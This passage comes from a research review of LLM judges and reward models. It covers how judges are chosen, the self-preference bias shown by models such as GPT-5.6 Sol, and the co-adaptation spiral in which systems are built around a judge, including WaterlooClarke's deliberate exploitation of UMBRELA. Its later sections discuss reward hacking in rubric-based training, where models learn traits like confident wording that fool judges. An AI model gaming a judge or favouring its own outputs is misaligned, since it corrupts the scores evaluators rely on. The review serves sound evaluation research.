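Best-of-n accuracy can miss such a gap because it checks only the final answer. A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a reward model that accepts it loses nothing. On solutions of this kind, the Qwen PRM found the error 54% of the time and the Skywork PRM 28%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also trained reward models on three kinds of step labels and found that the two metrics ranked them in opposite orders:

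| Source of the step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | Score for finding wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether solutions continued from that step reach the right answer | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| An LLM judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The best-of-8 differences are small, but a team that relied on them would have picked the worst of the three at finding mistakes. The answer key is therefore an oracle for final answers but not for reasoning, and neither version of γ measures whether the gold model rewards sound arguments.

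### A second loop in the safety test

Kim and colleagues then extended their benchmark design to programming and safety. They tested nine reward models on Llama3 with best-of-16 sampling and checked whether benchmark scores predicted the results. In programming, automatic tests determined which benchmark solutions were correct and whether the chosen programs worked, so neither check relied on a model's judgment. The new design predicted the results better than the existing benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench did.

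Safety has no such tests. The team used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort the benchmark's responses into good and bad. For harmful requests, it put each response into one of four categories, from full compliance to complete refusal, and the team split the categories at the midpoint. GPT-4o-mini also graded the outcome test by classifying whether the response each reward model picked was a refusal. That test used 200 prompts, half of them harmful.

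GPT-4o-mini's mistakes can therefore raise a reward model's scores on both the benchmark and the outcome test. The grading instructions count vague, deflecting answers to harmful requests as partial refusals, on the safe side of the midpoint. Suppose GPT-4o-mini wrongly puts some evasive but harmful answers in that category. A reward model that scores such answers highly will do well on the benchmark, because they are labelled good, and in the outcome test, because the answers it selects count as refusals. The benchmark can then seem to predict safety when it is partly predicting GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

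RewardBench and RM-Bench did not take their labels from this grading procedure, so the new design may have had an unfair advantage over them. Even so, the result was weak. The r² was not statistically significant, which Kim and colleagues attribute to instability in the LLM's judgments. The rank correlation was just over 0.6, below the roughly 0.7 needed for significance at the 5% level with nine models. Kim and colleagues conclude that their findings generalize beyond mathematics, but the programming results give only some support for this and the safety results very little. Using a few hundred human labels to measure the outcomes would have removed the circularity at modest cost.

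### What the answer key bought

If Kim and colleagues had had only the gold model, they could still have ranked the other 13 reward models and chosen nearly the same benchmark design, but they could not have known that either result was right. They could not have told from a high correlation with the gold-based γ whether the gold model's errors were adding noise or inflating the result.

They also could not have found out how good the gold model was, because its γ would have been 0 whether it picked the right answer 56% of the time or 26%. Swapping the reference would not have helped, since a Qwen gold model would also have had a γ of 0 and the Skywork PRM would have ranked below it. Comparing the two models' scores would have shown where they disagreed, but telling which model was right would have required the correct answers.

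Grading against an answer key took little effort here, because MATH500 came with one and the 500,000 responses for each reward model could be graded automatically. The key was most useful for checking the reference, which takes far fewer labels than replacing the reference with the key. The 500 best-of-64 choices used to select the Skywork PRM already showed that it was wrong on 44% of the problems.

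## How LLM judges are chosen and how far the choice shapes the ranking

Few evaluations of open-ended answers have an answer key like the one for MATH500, so researchers choose an LLM judge on other grounds. They usually pick the strongest model available or the one that agrees best with a set of human labels. That model then scores new models, and often itself and other models from its family.

Lianmin Zheng and colleagues popularized this procedure in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for chatbots. They used GPT-4, the strongest model of the time, as their main judge and compared its choices between pairs of answers with people's choices. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people on 80–85% of comparisons and that people agreed with one another on 81–82%. Because GPT-4 agreed with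 people about as often as they agreed with one another, it seemed good enough to replace them. *Engineering AI Judge Systems* (2024) described a strong model such as GPT-4 as developers' usual choice.

Some teams now choose a judge by testing several candidates. For *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that research everyday and work questions, experts marked 20 reports against 402 pass/fail criteria. The team then compared 11 configurations of four leading models with the experts' marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning effort matched the experts on 84.25% of criteria. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised this only to 84.33%, so the team runs its judge once per report. *JudgeArena* (2026), a toolkit for such evaluations, takes its default settings from an automated search over judge models, prompts, output formats and other options. A wider search makes the winner's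 curse more of a concern, because the top score is more likely to overstate how good the chosen judge is.

When there are no human labels, researchers can use other models to choose a judge. DeShong and colleagues found that two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, tied on their main criterion. They gave three reasons for choosing Qwen, all measures of its closeness to the same two commercial judges. They present Qwen as a candidate for expert review, not as a validated judge.

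### What agreement and consistency scores miss

The most detailed evidence on these selection metrics comes from *Reliability without Validity*, which tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench's 2,391 human-labelled comparisons, 20 of the 21 judges agreed with people between 80% and 85% of the time. The same judges were much further apart on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers:

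| Judge | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% |

Llama scores less than one point below Gemini on MT-Bench, so a team choosing by that benchmark might pick Llama because it is cheaper. On JudgeBench, Llama scores 30 points below Gemini and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It falls from fifth place to 20th in the paper's tables, a drop of 15 places, although the summary gives the largest shift as 14.

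MT-Bench can't separate good judges because its labels record human preferences, and people disagree on roughly a fifth of comparisons. The best judges all score near the ceiling set by that disagreement, so a half-point difference is little help in choosing between them.

Chance matches explain only part of the gap the paper found between raw agreement and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance. On MT-Bench, κ ranges from 0.38 to 0.51, but 85% raw agreement would give a κ of 0.77 if the chance of matching were one in three, or 0.70 if it were one in two. Ties probably account for much of the rest of the gap. The raw agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, while κ appears to include them, so a judge that rarely declares a tie looks better on raw agreement. A team that needs a judge to recognize equally good answers should count the ties.

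Consistency is an even weaker guide, since two judges in the paper were consistent but biased toward answers in one position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, 0.992, yet it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and about 62%. Swapping the order of the answers exposes this bias, which rerunning the judge only repeats. The swap is worth repeating on hard items, because order can matter more there. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict after a swap on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of the harder JudgeBench pairs.

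An overall score can also hide a weakness that matters for a particular job. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o on a knowledge test, at 60.7%, but was 10.8 points worse at noticing logical errors and 15.4 points worse at ignoring the order of answers. A team that switches to a smaller judge from the same family to save money should therefore test that judge separately.

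High agreement on these benchmarks doesn't tell us how a judge will treat its own answers, which is what worries people most about LLM judges, because the benchmark answers come mostly from other, older models.

### Telling deserved self-preference from bias

A strong model may rank its own answers first because they are the best, so counting how often it does this can't establish bias. Comparing its scores for its own answers with human scores can't either, because it may score all answers more leniently than people do.

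Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with both problems in one regression. In slightly simplified notation, the score that judge j gives an answer is

score = α + δ_j + β_j·S + γ_j·own + λ·family + η + ε.

S is the human score for the same answer, and β_j measures how closely the judge follows it. The constant δ_j is the judge's general leniency, and η accounts for differences between criteria such as helpfulness and conciseness. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient γ_j is the self-preference that quality does not explain. The variable "family" is 1 for answers by other models in the judge's family, and its coefficient λ is the equivalent preference for those answers. Finally, α is a common starting level and ε is random error.

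Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. When people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to the other. If the judge's own answers are worse than its rivals', this bonus may only raise their average score to the rivals' level, and a simple comparison of averages would not reveal it.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the method to nine models' answers to 596 prompts, with three human raters per answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The effects were small, but so were the differences between good models. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, about as much as the self-preference effect.

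Noise in the human scores, S, makes the regression correct too little for quality, so some deserved preference ends up in γ. For example, if an unbiased judge's own answers are truly 0.04 better than the rest and half of the variation in human scores is noise, the regression will give a γ of 0.02. That is the size of effect in the study. Its three raters all gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was fairly low (a Krippendorff's α of 0.28). Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noise can inflate their estimates, but they found similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in an unrelated model family. Noise in the human ratings alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern, though judges can share preferences that people lack.

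### Eight models that answered and judged medical questions

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, studied much newer models with a different control. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. They measured self-preference as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models, minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased just because its answers are good.

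On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the others did, out of seven possible. All eight judges favoured themselves, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Rivals beaten, by its own ranking | Rivals beaten, by the other judges' rankings | Places gained from its own judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 48% | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 62% | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 56% | 1.24 |
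| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 86% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 47% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 50% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 14% | 0.32 |

The third column can be calculated from the study's other figures, because an answer's rank determines how many of its seven rivals it beats. Opus 5 has the highest win rate in its own rankings, but the other judges would give it most of those wins too. Sol's win rate nearly doubles when Sol is the judge. The Qwen models seldom rank their own answers above any rival's, so a test based only on wins would not detect self-preference, but they still rank their answers higher than other judges do.

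These differences are large enough to change the winner. Terra gives its own answers an average place of 1.44. Only one answer can come first each time, so no rival can average better than 3 − 1.44 = 1.56 in Terra's rankings, and Terra would finish first if it were the only judge. The eight judges together put Opus 5 first by a wide margin, with an average place of 1.89 against Terra's 3.37.

Hiding who wrote each answer and removing the scoring criteria did little to reduce self-preference. Ansari and colleagues hid authorship in their main experiment, and revealing it slightly reduced self-preference, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria left self-preference at 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly change with the length of the conversation. The judges probably respond to style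 or to the kinds of evidence they would have used themselves.

The study measures how much a judge disagrees with other judges rather than how accurate it is. Its physician review is unfinished, so Sol could in principle be the only judge that correctly identifies good medical answers. The comparison also slightly overstates self-promotion, because the other seven judges push everyone else's answers down when they move their own up. If every judge promotes its own answers by d places, the measured effect is 8d/7, so a measured 1.22 places would correspond to a true promotion of 1.07.

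Sol showed the same pattern in unrelated work. *K-Bench* (2026) tests models on real requests to scientific AI agents and uses three judges, two of which are also contestants. Sol was the strictest judge and the only one to rank Sol first. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two gave 8.15 and 8.29. It also ranked a sibling, GPT-5.6 Luna, second out of nine, while both other judges ranked Luna fourth. Because the two contestants are a majority of the panel, the benchmark's authors prefer the neutral judge's ranking wherever it differs from the panel's.

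A strict judge can favor its own answers and still give them low raw scores. In the medical study, Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but still ranked them above nearly all the others. *K-Bench* avoids this problem by taking the gap between the scores a judge gives itself and those it gives other models, then subtracting the corresponding gap in its peers' scores.

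### Judges that mark themselves down

Self-preference is common but not universal. Yang and colleagues tried to control for quality by comparing only answers of about equal merit. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no other role in the study, scored 2,000 answers from 20 models on a ten-point scale. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

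Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, in both orders. To measure self-preference, Yang and colleagues took the rate at which a model picked its own answer both times and subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat's rates were 74% and 43%, a self-preference of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's were 19% and 42%, a self-preference of −23 points. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three had a self-preference close to zero.

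A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama-3.2-3B picked its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time and other answers just as rarely, apparently because its choice nearly always changed with the order. The standard of equal quality is also shaky. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling answers equal. When three experts grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult answers by quality, they agreed with the method on 80% of pairs. If the two scoring models underrate some model's style, the method will count that model as biased even when it correctly picks its own answers.

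An average across judges can also mislead, because one judge can account for much of it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.067 for judges' preference for their own model family. Dropping the Qwen judge lowers the score to 0.037, while dropping any other judge raises it to between 0.071 and 0.091. A team therefore has to measure its own judge to know how strongly that judge favors its own family.

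### What happened when researchers swapped the judge

Self-preference is a reason to expect rankings to depend on the judge. Researchers can test this by repeating an evaluation with a different judge, and some of the results are reassuring.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether an LLM judge can tell how capable a model is from tasks the model has already solved. The judge compares two correct solutions and decides which came from the more capable model. The researchers use many such verdicts to predict each model's ability on harder tasks, then check the prediction against the model's measured results on those tasks.

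For each group of new models, the team took the three strongest models from the previous six months and chose as judge the one whose verdicts gave the lowest prediction error on other earlier models. This procedure is less circular than it first appears, because the measured abilities came from the benchmarks' own scoring of the harder tasks and the judges did not affect what counted as correct.

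The team then repeated the work with all three candidates. Switching judges changed the mean squared error on a task by a median of 0.30. The median gap between pairwise judging and scoring one solution at a time was 0.78, and the gap to a baseline that ignores the solutions was 1.09. Excluding cases in which a judge assessed its own solutions made no difference. The advantage of pairwise judging over those two alternatives therefore doesn't depend on which of the three candidates was the judge.

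Finer conclusions are less secure. The shift of 0.30 is about as large as the method's average error of 0.26. In mathematics, pairwise judging had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.66 for the runner-up, a prediction from numerical summaries of the text. In science, the lead over the runner-up was only 0.10. Both leads are smaller than the shift, so another judge could plausibly reverse either order.

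Swapping judges also can't reveal errors that all the candidate judges share. The test covered models from late 2025 and early 2026. When the first wave of reasoning models arrived in early 2025, judges from late 2024 underestimated them on mathematics by two to three units, on a scale where the strongest earlier models were only a few tenths apart. Agreement among three judges from late 2024 would have given little protection against that error.

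Swapping one LLM judge for another is a fair test only if the scoring template suits each judge. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, study how well written criteria, scored by an LLM judge, predict real human decisions such as which papers a conference accepts. To check whether they had fitted the template to their main judge, which would put other judges at a disadvantage, they let the strongest and weakest rival judges each choose their own template. The overall result barely changed, although judges differed on single criteria. The design probably helped, because a separate model learns from human decisions how much weight to give each criterion and can discount the ones that a judge scores badly.

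Part of any change after switching judges is ordinary randomness. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) used AI judges to decide the outcomes of moves in wargames. When the judges ruled without a fixed procedure, rerunning the same judge changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another developer's judge, which added only about two to four percentage points. Without the rerun, the team would have attributed these changes to the choice of judge, when most came from the lack of a fixed procedure.

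### The choice of a comparison model

Researchers who compare answers in pairs often choose one fixed model to compare the others with, as well as a judge. With 20 models, this reduces the number of comparisons per question from 190 to 19. The strongest model is a poor choice for this role because it wins too often.

Suppose contestant B's odds of beating any opponent are 1.65 times contestant A's. Against a comparison model as strong as A, A wins 50% of the time and B wins 62%. Against a model that beats A 95% of the time, A wins 5% and B wins 8%. With 500 questions, the first gap is nearly four standard errors wide and the second is about two, so the same difference in quality is much harder to detect with the stronger comparison model. A very weak comparison model also makes the difference hard to detect, because both contestants beat it almost every time.

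The judges put Claude Opus 5 first in 69% of the medical rankings. If Opus 5 were the comparison model, the other seven models would all lose to it in each of those rankings, and the results wouldn't show which of the seven was best. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks near the middle, so it would lose about half its comparisons and separate the other models better. A very strong comparison model is still useful for checking whether any model has caught up with the leader.

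A model that would otherwise make a good comparison model can become a poor one when it is also the judge. In the other judges' rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol beats its rivals 48% of the time, which is close to ideal for a comparison model. But in its own ranking it beats them 89.5% of the time, so its rivals would win few comparisons and be harder to tell apart.

### When the choice of judge changes a ranking

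Suppose judge j adds a bonus f to each system's true score, positive or negative. The gap it reports between systems A and B is then

reported gap = true gap + f_jA − f_jB.

A judge's general leniency adds the same amount to both models' scores, so it cancels out of the difference between them. But it still affects how many answers pass a fixed mark, which is the measure Bloom's comparison uses. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that leniency varied widely even among equally accurate judges, so changing the judge can alter every model's pass rate without changing the ranking.

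A judge reverses the order of two systems when it favours the weaker one by more than the true gap between them. In the medical study, the models in third to sixth place were within 0.70 places of each other, which is less than most judges' self-preference, so their order could easily depend on the judge. The two Qwen models were 1.90 places behind the rest, and Qwen 3.5 122B still put its own answers near the bottom even though it favoured itself by 0.73 places.

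The effect also depends on how much weight the favouring judge has. Sol's preference for itself, 2.94 places, improved its average place by 0.37 on a panel of eight and would improve it by about one place on a panel of three. In the eight-judge ranking, leaving each model's own rankings out of its average moves Sol from fourth to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5, and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

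*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* found that the choice of judge model had more influence than any other design decision, including the prompt and the rating scale. All of these decisions mattered more on subjective or ambiguous items, such as whether a comment is toxic, than on clearer ones. Many alignment evaluations use subjective items.

The total number of passes can stay nearly the same while many individual rulings change. In the wargame study, replacing one judge with a panel changed 40 rulings but moved the number of passes by only eight, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. A conclusion about the total would still hold, but a conclusion about a few particular cases might not. One of the study's findings, based on 190 rulings, held in the first run of every judge tried, but four of the six judges changed another finding that was based on 15.

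## Why a judge's validation expires once systems are built with it

A judge can pass a valid check against human labels and later become unreliable because builders put it inside their systems. Dietz (2026), in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, calls this the co-adaptation spiral. Her examples come from search and from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search system has found. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same double role in alignment, where developers use LLM-graded checklists both to evaluate models and to reward them during training.

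### How an independent judge becomes circular

The circularity begins with a sound validation. In 2024, the organizers of a RAG task at TREC, the yearly US search-system tests, graded the entries with UMBRELA, an open-source LLM judge of whether a passage is relevant to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared UMBRELA's ranking of the systems with the human assessors' ranking and found a Kendall's τ of 0.89. Kendall's τ is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed on about one pair of systems in 18. The study concluded that UMBRELA could replace fully manual judgments.

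Builders then use such a judge inside their systems, where it can reorder search results, filter training data or label new training examples. Judging and re-ranking are so similar that when *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used ranking models as judges, the models matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40–50% of cases.

Systems built with a judge get better, and human assessors confirm the improvement. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes a 2024 entry that used an LLM relevance prompt to reorder the organizers' baseline results. The reordering lifted the baseline from ninth place to fourth in the human ranking, so builders have a good reason to keep using judges this way.

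Finally, the judge grades systems that were built using its own judgments, so a system's score now depends partly on how closely it follows the judge. Nobody has cheated and the judge may not have changed, but the original validation covered systems that were mostly built without it.

Dietz illustrates the result with the BM25 formula. If BM25's own top 20 results define what is relevant, BM25 gets a perfect score, and any other system can raise its score by sorting its results with BM25. The problem is harder to see with an LLM judge, because the judge is usually right and copying it usually helps.

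Dietz gives four conditions for trusting an LLM judge. The judge should be independent of the systems it grades, answer narrow questions instead of giving one overall verdict, rely on human-made material that an LLM can't guess, and be checked regularly against people. An evaluator can arrange the last three, but independence also depends on what builders do. Researchers often assume that a validation will carry over to future systems. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), for instance, offers a judge checked on existing entries for scoring future ones.

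### What happened when every system used the judge

Clarke and Dietz simulated the end of the spiral with the 2024 data. They sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, keeping the original order for ties, and then scored the new lists once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human labels. They used NDCG, which gives more credit for relevant documents near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ordering.

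| Systems compared | τ before re-ranking | τ after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Re-ranking consistently improved the systems' scores from human assessors. But the clearest result of the experiment was that UMBRELA inflated the scores of re-ranked systems. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human assessment.

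The drop in τ is harder to interpret. Before any re-ranking, UMBRELA put about 24% of pairs among the best 20 systems in the wrong order, and re-ranking raised that only to 28%. People had judged only 27 queries. The figure for the best five systems is based on ten pairs, and a random ordering would do as badly about a quarter of the time.

Re-ranking every system's results with the same judge also makes the systems more alike, so they would be harder to rank by any measure, including a second set of human labels. The experiment had no control to separate this effect from circularity, such as re-ranking the results with a different judge of similar quality and checking whether UMBRELA's agreement with people fell as far.

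It was also an extreme case, because the systems used the exact labels that would later grade them. But approximating those labels can be enough. In 2024, the WaterlooClarke team set out to exploit the automatic evaluation. It pooled the top 20 documents from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them with an older prompt, and then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs. The entry came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment. The same team's re-ranked baseline did about equally well under both, at third and fourth, so using an LLM judge as a component doesn't always distort the evaluation.

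### What a system gains from knowing the evaluation

In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much builders could gain from different kinds of information about an evaluation. They built Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations, and scored it with Auto-ARGUE, an LLM judge running on Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the 19 report requests in the test, human assessors had written, without help from an LLM, about 10 to 20 "nuggets", which are questions with correct answers that a good report should cover.

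Crucible was designed with Auto-ARGUE in mind, and it beat Ginger, a similar system built for another evaluation, by 16% to 100% depending on the measure. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much knowing about Auto-ARGUE helped.

In one test, Crucible used Auto-ARGUE's own prompt to remove sentences whose citations didn't support them, and its citation score rose by 18–20%. In another, it received the human-written nuggets and covered 44–59% more of them. With both advantages, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

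The nugget result is an upper limit, because the team gave Crucible the grading nuggets instead of making it guess them. Crucible did guess some nuggets on its own, such as how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay one plaintiff. But in a 2025 TREC task, better guesses raised the share of nuggets covered only from 0.27 to 0.33. Leaked nuggets would also inflate scores if people did the grading, so this part of the experiment is mainly about secrecy, not LLM judges.

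*Insider Knowledge* has little human evidence on whether the reports improved. Team members compared two reports on one topic and disagreed about which had more relevant facts, though one found the filtered report's citations more faithful. The team recommends citation filtering for future systems but treats the near-perfect scores as artefacts. Both positions are reasonable, since a component can improve a system somewhat and still make its score much too high.

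### When the best systems pass every check

Dietz also argues that a judge can separate systems only by the qualities it detects, so once the best systems all have those qualities, it can't rank them. This ceiling differs from the one set by a reference's accuracy, because a judge can reach it without making any mistakes about the things it checks.

A small model shows how this can happen. Let a system's quality be C + U, where C is everything the judge checks and U is everything it misses. Suppose the judge measures C perfectly, and C and U vary independently across systems, with normal distributions and standard deviations s_C and s_U. The judge then puts this share of pairs in the wrong order:

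arctan(s_U/s_C)/π.

If s_C is 10 points and s_U is 3, the judge gets 9% of pairs wrong. Suppose builders then optimize for C until their systems differ on it by only 2 points. The judge now gets 31% wrong, although neither the judge nor the variation in U has changed.

Leniency can lower the ceiling further, because a judge that gives full marks to both good and excellent answers can't tell them apart. Dietz cites *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of LLM judges that overrate relevance.

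The best evidence for the ceiling comes from the *Insider Knowledge* team's entries to TREC 2025. In a task that Auto-ARGUE graded, citation filtering raised the citation score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the team's approaches then all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another task, where people checked the citations, the approaches still differed widely, scoring from 0.59 to 0.80. But the tasks differed, so part of the contrast may come from the material.

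Dietz suggests testing whether a judge can still tell better systems from the best ones after all of them have adopted LLM-judge components. The test would need two independent sets of human labels. If the judge's agreement with people falls while the two human sets still agree, the judge has reached the limit of what it can distinguish. If the human sets stop agreeing too, the systems may be too similar to rank.

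### Did agreement fall the following year?

The retrieval results from TREC 2025 don't show the drop in agreement between LLM judges and people that Clarke and Dietz predicted would come as builders adopted the judges. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, graded search results on 22 topics with human assessors and with an ensemble of LLMs that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3. The two methods put the same system first and the same ten systems in the top ten. For the best 20, the published NDCG scores give a τ of 0.81, compared with UMBRELA's 0.51 a year earlier. Within the 2025 top ten, τ is 0.51, so the LLMs order about a quarter of the pairs of systems differently from the human assessors.

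Many of these systems relied heavily on language models, and five of the top ten generated text during search. A baseline that used a Qwen3 model to rank documents came seventh in both rankings, so having a related model in the ensemble gave the baseline no visible advantage.

These results show that a new judge can rank current systems well, but not that an old validation still holds. The LLMs also had human help, because people had checked and edited the list of subtopics that both the LLMs and the human assessors received. When Upadhyay and colleagues automated the whole evaluation of written answers, including the choice of relevant documents, agreement on the main score was weaker than when people made the relevance judgments.

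*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) tested UMBRELA's prompt on 2025 systems by using it to grade their full answers. On the RAG task, τ was 0.49 with one underlying model and 0.51 with another. A version of τ that gives more weight to the top ranks was 0.21 and 0.33, respectively. The gap between these results and the original 0.89 can't measure how much the validation has decayed, because grading a long answer is a different task from grading a passage.

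### Other ways a validation stops holding

Systems that copy the judge are only one cause of an outdated validation. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* adds a fourteenth pattern, predictable secrets, to the thirteen in its overview, and pairs each with a way to measure the damage. Seven of them can make an earlier validation misleading:

| Pattern | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Old systems | The validation used systems that are now out of date | Repeat it on recent systems |
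| LLM evolution | The provider changes or retires the judge's model | Repeat it with the current version |
| Ignored label correlation | Rankings match even though individual labels don't | Compare the labels item by item |
| Test set leak | An LLM saw the test's labels in training | Collect labels on new topics |
| Self-training collapse | Judges and systems train on each other's output | Track agreement with fixed human labels |
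| Predictable secrets | An LLM can guess the human-made answer key | Ask an LLM to guess it |
| Rubber-stamp effect | People approve LLM labels without thinking | Compare with labels people made unaided |

TREC 2025 shows why researchers should compare individual labels as well as rankings. In a separate task, teams tried to predict human relevance grades on a five-point scale, and the best entries matched only 30–34% of them. Errors on single documents can cancel out over a whole ranking, but they can still harm a system trained on the same labels.

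### Can builders copy every safeguard?

Evaluators often try to protect a judge with ensembles, hidden labels or varied prompts. Dietz claims that none of these is a lasting defence, because builders can put the same measures into their systems. The web essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that a system can train against an ensemble, and that judges from different families still share training data. On this view, only human judgment stays outside the system.

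One response is to keep the judge's model and prompt secret so that builders can't train against it. Training experiments show that a separate judge can catch some failures. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and looks for a growing gap between their scores. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found such a gap when the training judge answered without reasoning first. When the training judge did reason first, the separate judge's scores rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

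That sudden rise could mean better answers or a trick that works on both judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as training that increases the part of a judge's score that comes from bias. If both judges reward confident wording, for example, both scores will rise as the model learns to sound confident, and no gap will appear between them. *Rubric Dropout* points out that a fixed bias can't create or hide a gap, but this bias grows during training.

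Builders also learn about a sealed judge each time they see a score, as they do about reused held-out data. And the WaterlooClarke entry did well under UMBRELA with a different prompt. Sealing therefore slows the spiral, especially if builders get few scores, but it doesn't stop them from approximating the judge.

The other half of the claim, that builders can't embed human judgment, is also too strong. A reward model trained on human preferences is an attempt to do that. In search, *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trained small judges on a few hundred human labels per topic. These judges reproduced human labels better than the other automatic methods tested, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.81 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. A builder with those labels could use the same judges to rank documents.

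Builders can copy only judgments that people have already made, not a verdict on an answer nobody has read yet. Even new verdicts aren't completely reliable, because a system can learn to write answers that people tend to overrate.

Evaluators can also use facts that the system doesn't have access to. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), the evaluators controlled the document collection, so they knew which questions it couldn't answer. A product that answered those questions wasn't relying on the documents. The products had similar accuracy on the questions they attempted, but the rate at which they declined to answer varied by a factor of fifty. To pass this test, a builder who knows about it still has to make the system detect when the documents lack an answer, which improves the system. The test also needs answerable questions, or a system could pass by always declining.

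*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) uses a similar idea to test judges. It plants false claims in the source that a model reads, then has judges check the model's answer against the original source. The design company Canva, one of the case studies in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, has an LLM invent a document and a query someone might use to find it again, so the right result is known from the start. Canva's search system contains no LLM, and the company then tests it with real users.

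A narrower but still important part of Dietz's claim remains. If a judge consists only of a public model and a prompt, builders can run it themselves and optimize for it, however well it agreed with past human labels. An evaluation lasts longer if it adds information that builders don't have, such as a new human verdict, a hidden fact or an event that hasn't happened yet. It is hard to think of a hidden fact that would settle questions of tact or helpfulness, so new human judgments of such qualities are hard to replace.

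### Repeating the validation on current systems

Dietz concludes that a judge's validation applies only to the datasets, human labels and kinds of system it covered, and that researchers should repeat the validation in every evaluation cycle. Farzi and colleagues built Auto-Judge for this purpose. It runs judges on each year's new TREC entries while the official scores are still secret, so no model can have trained on those scores. It also hides team names and can insert altered documents to test whether they fool a judge.

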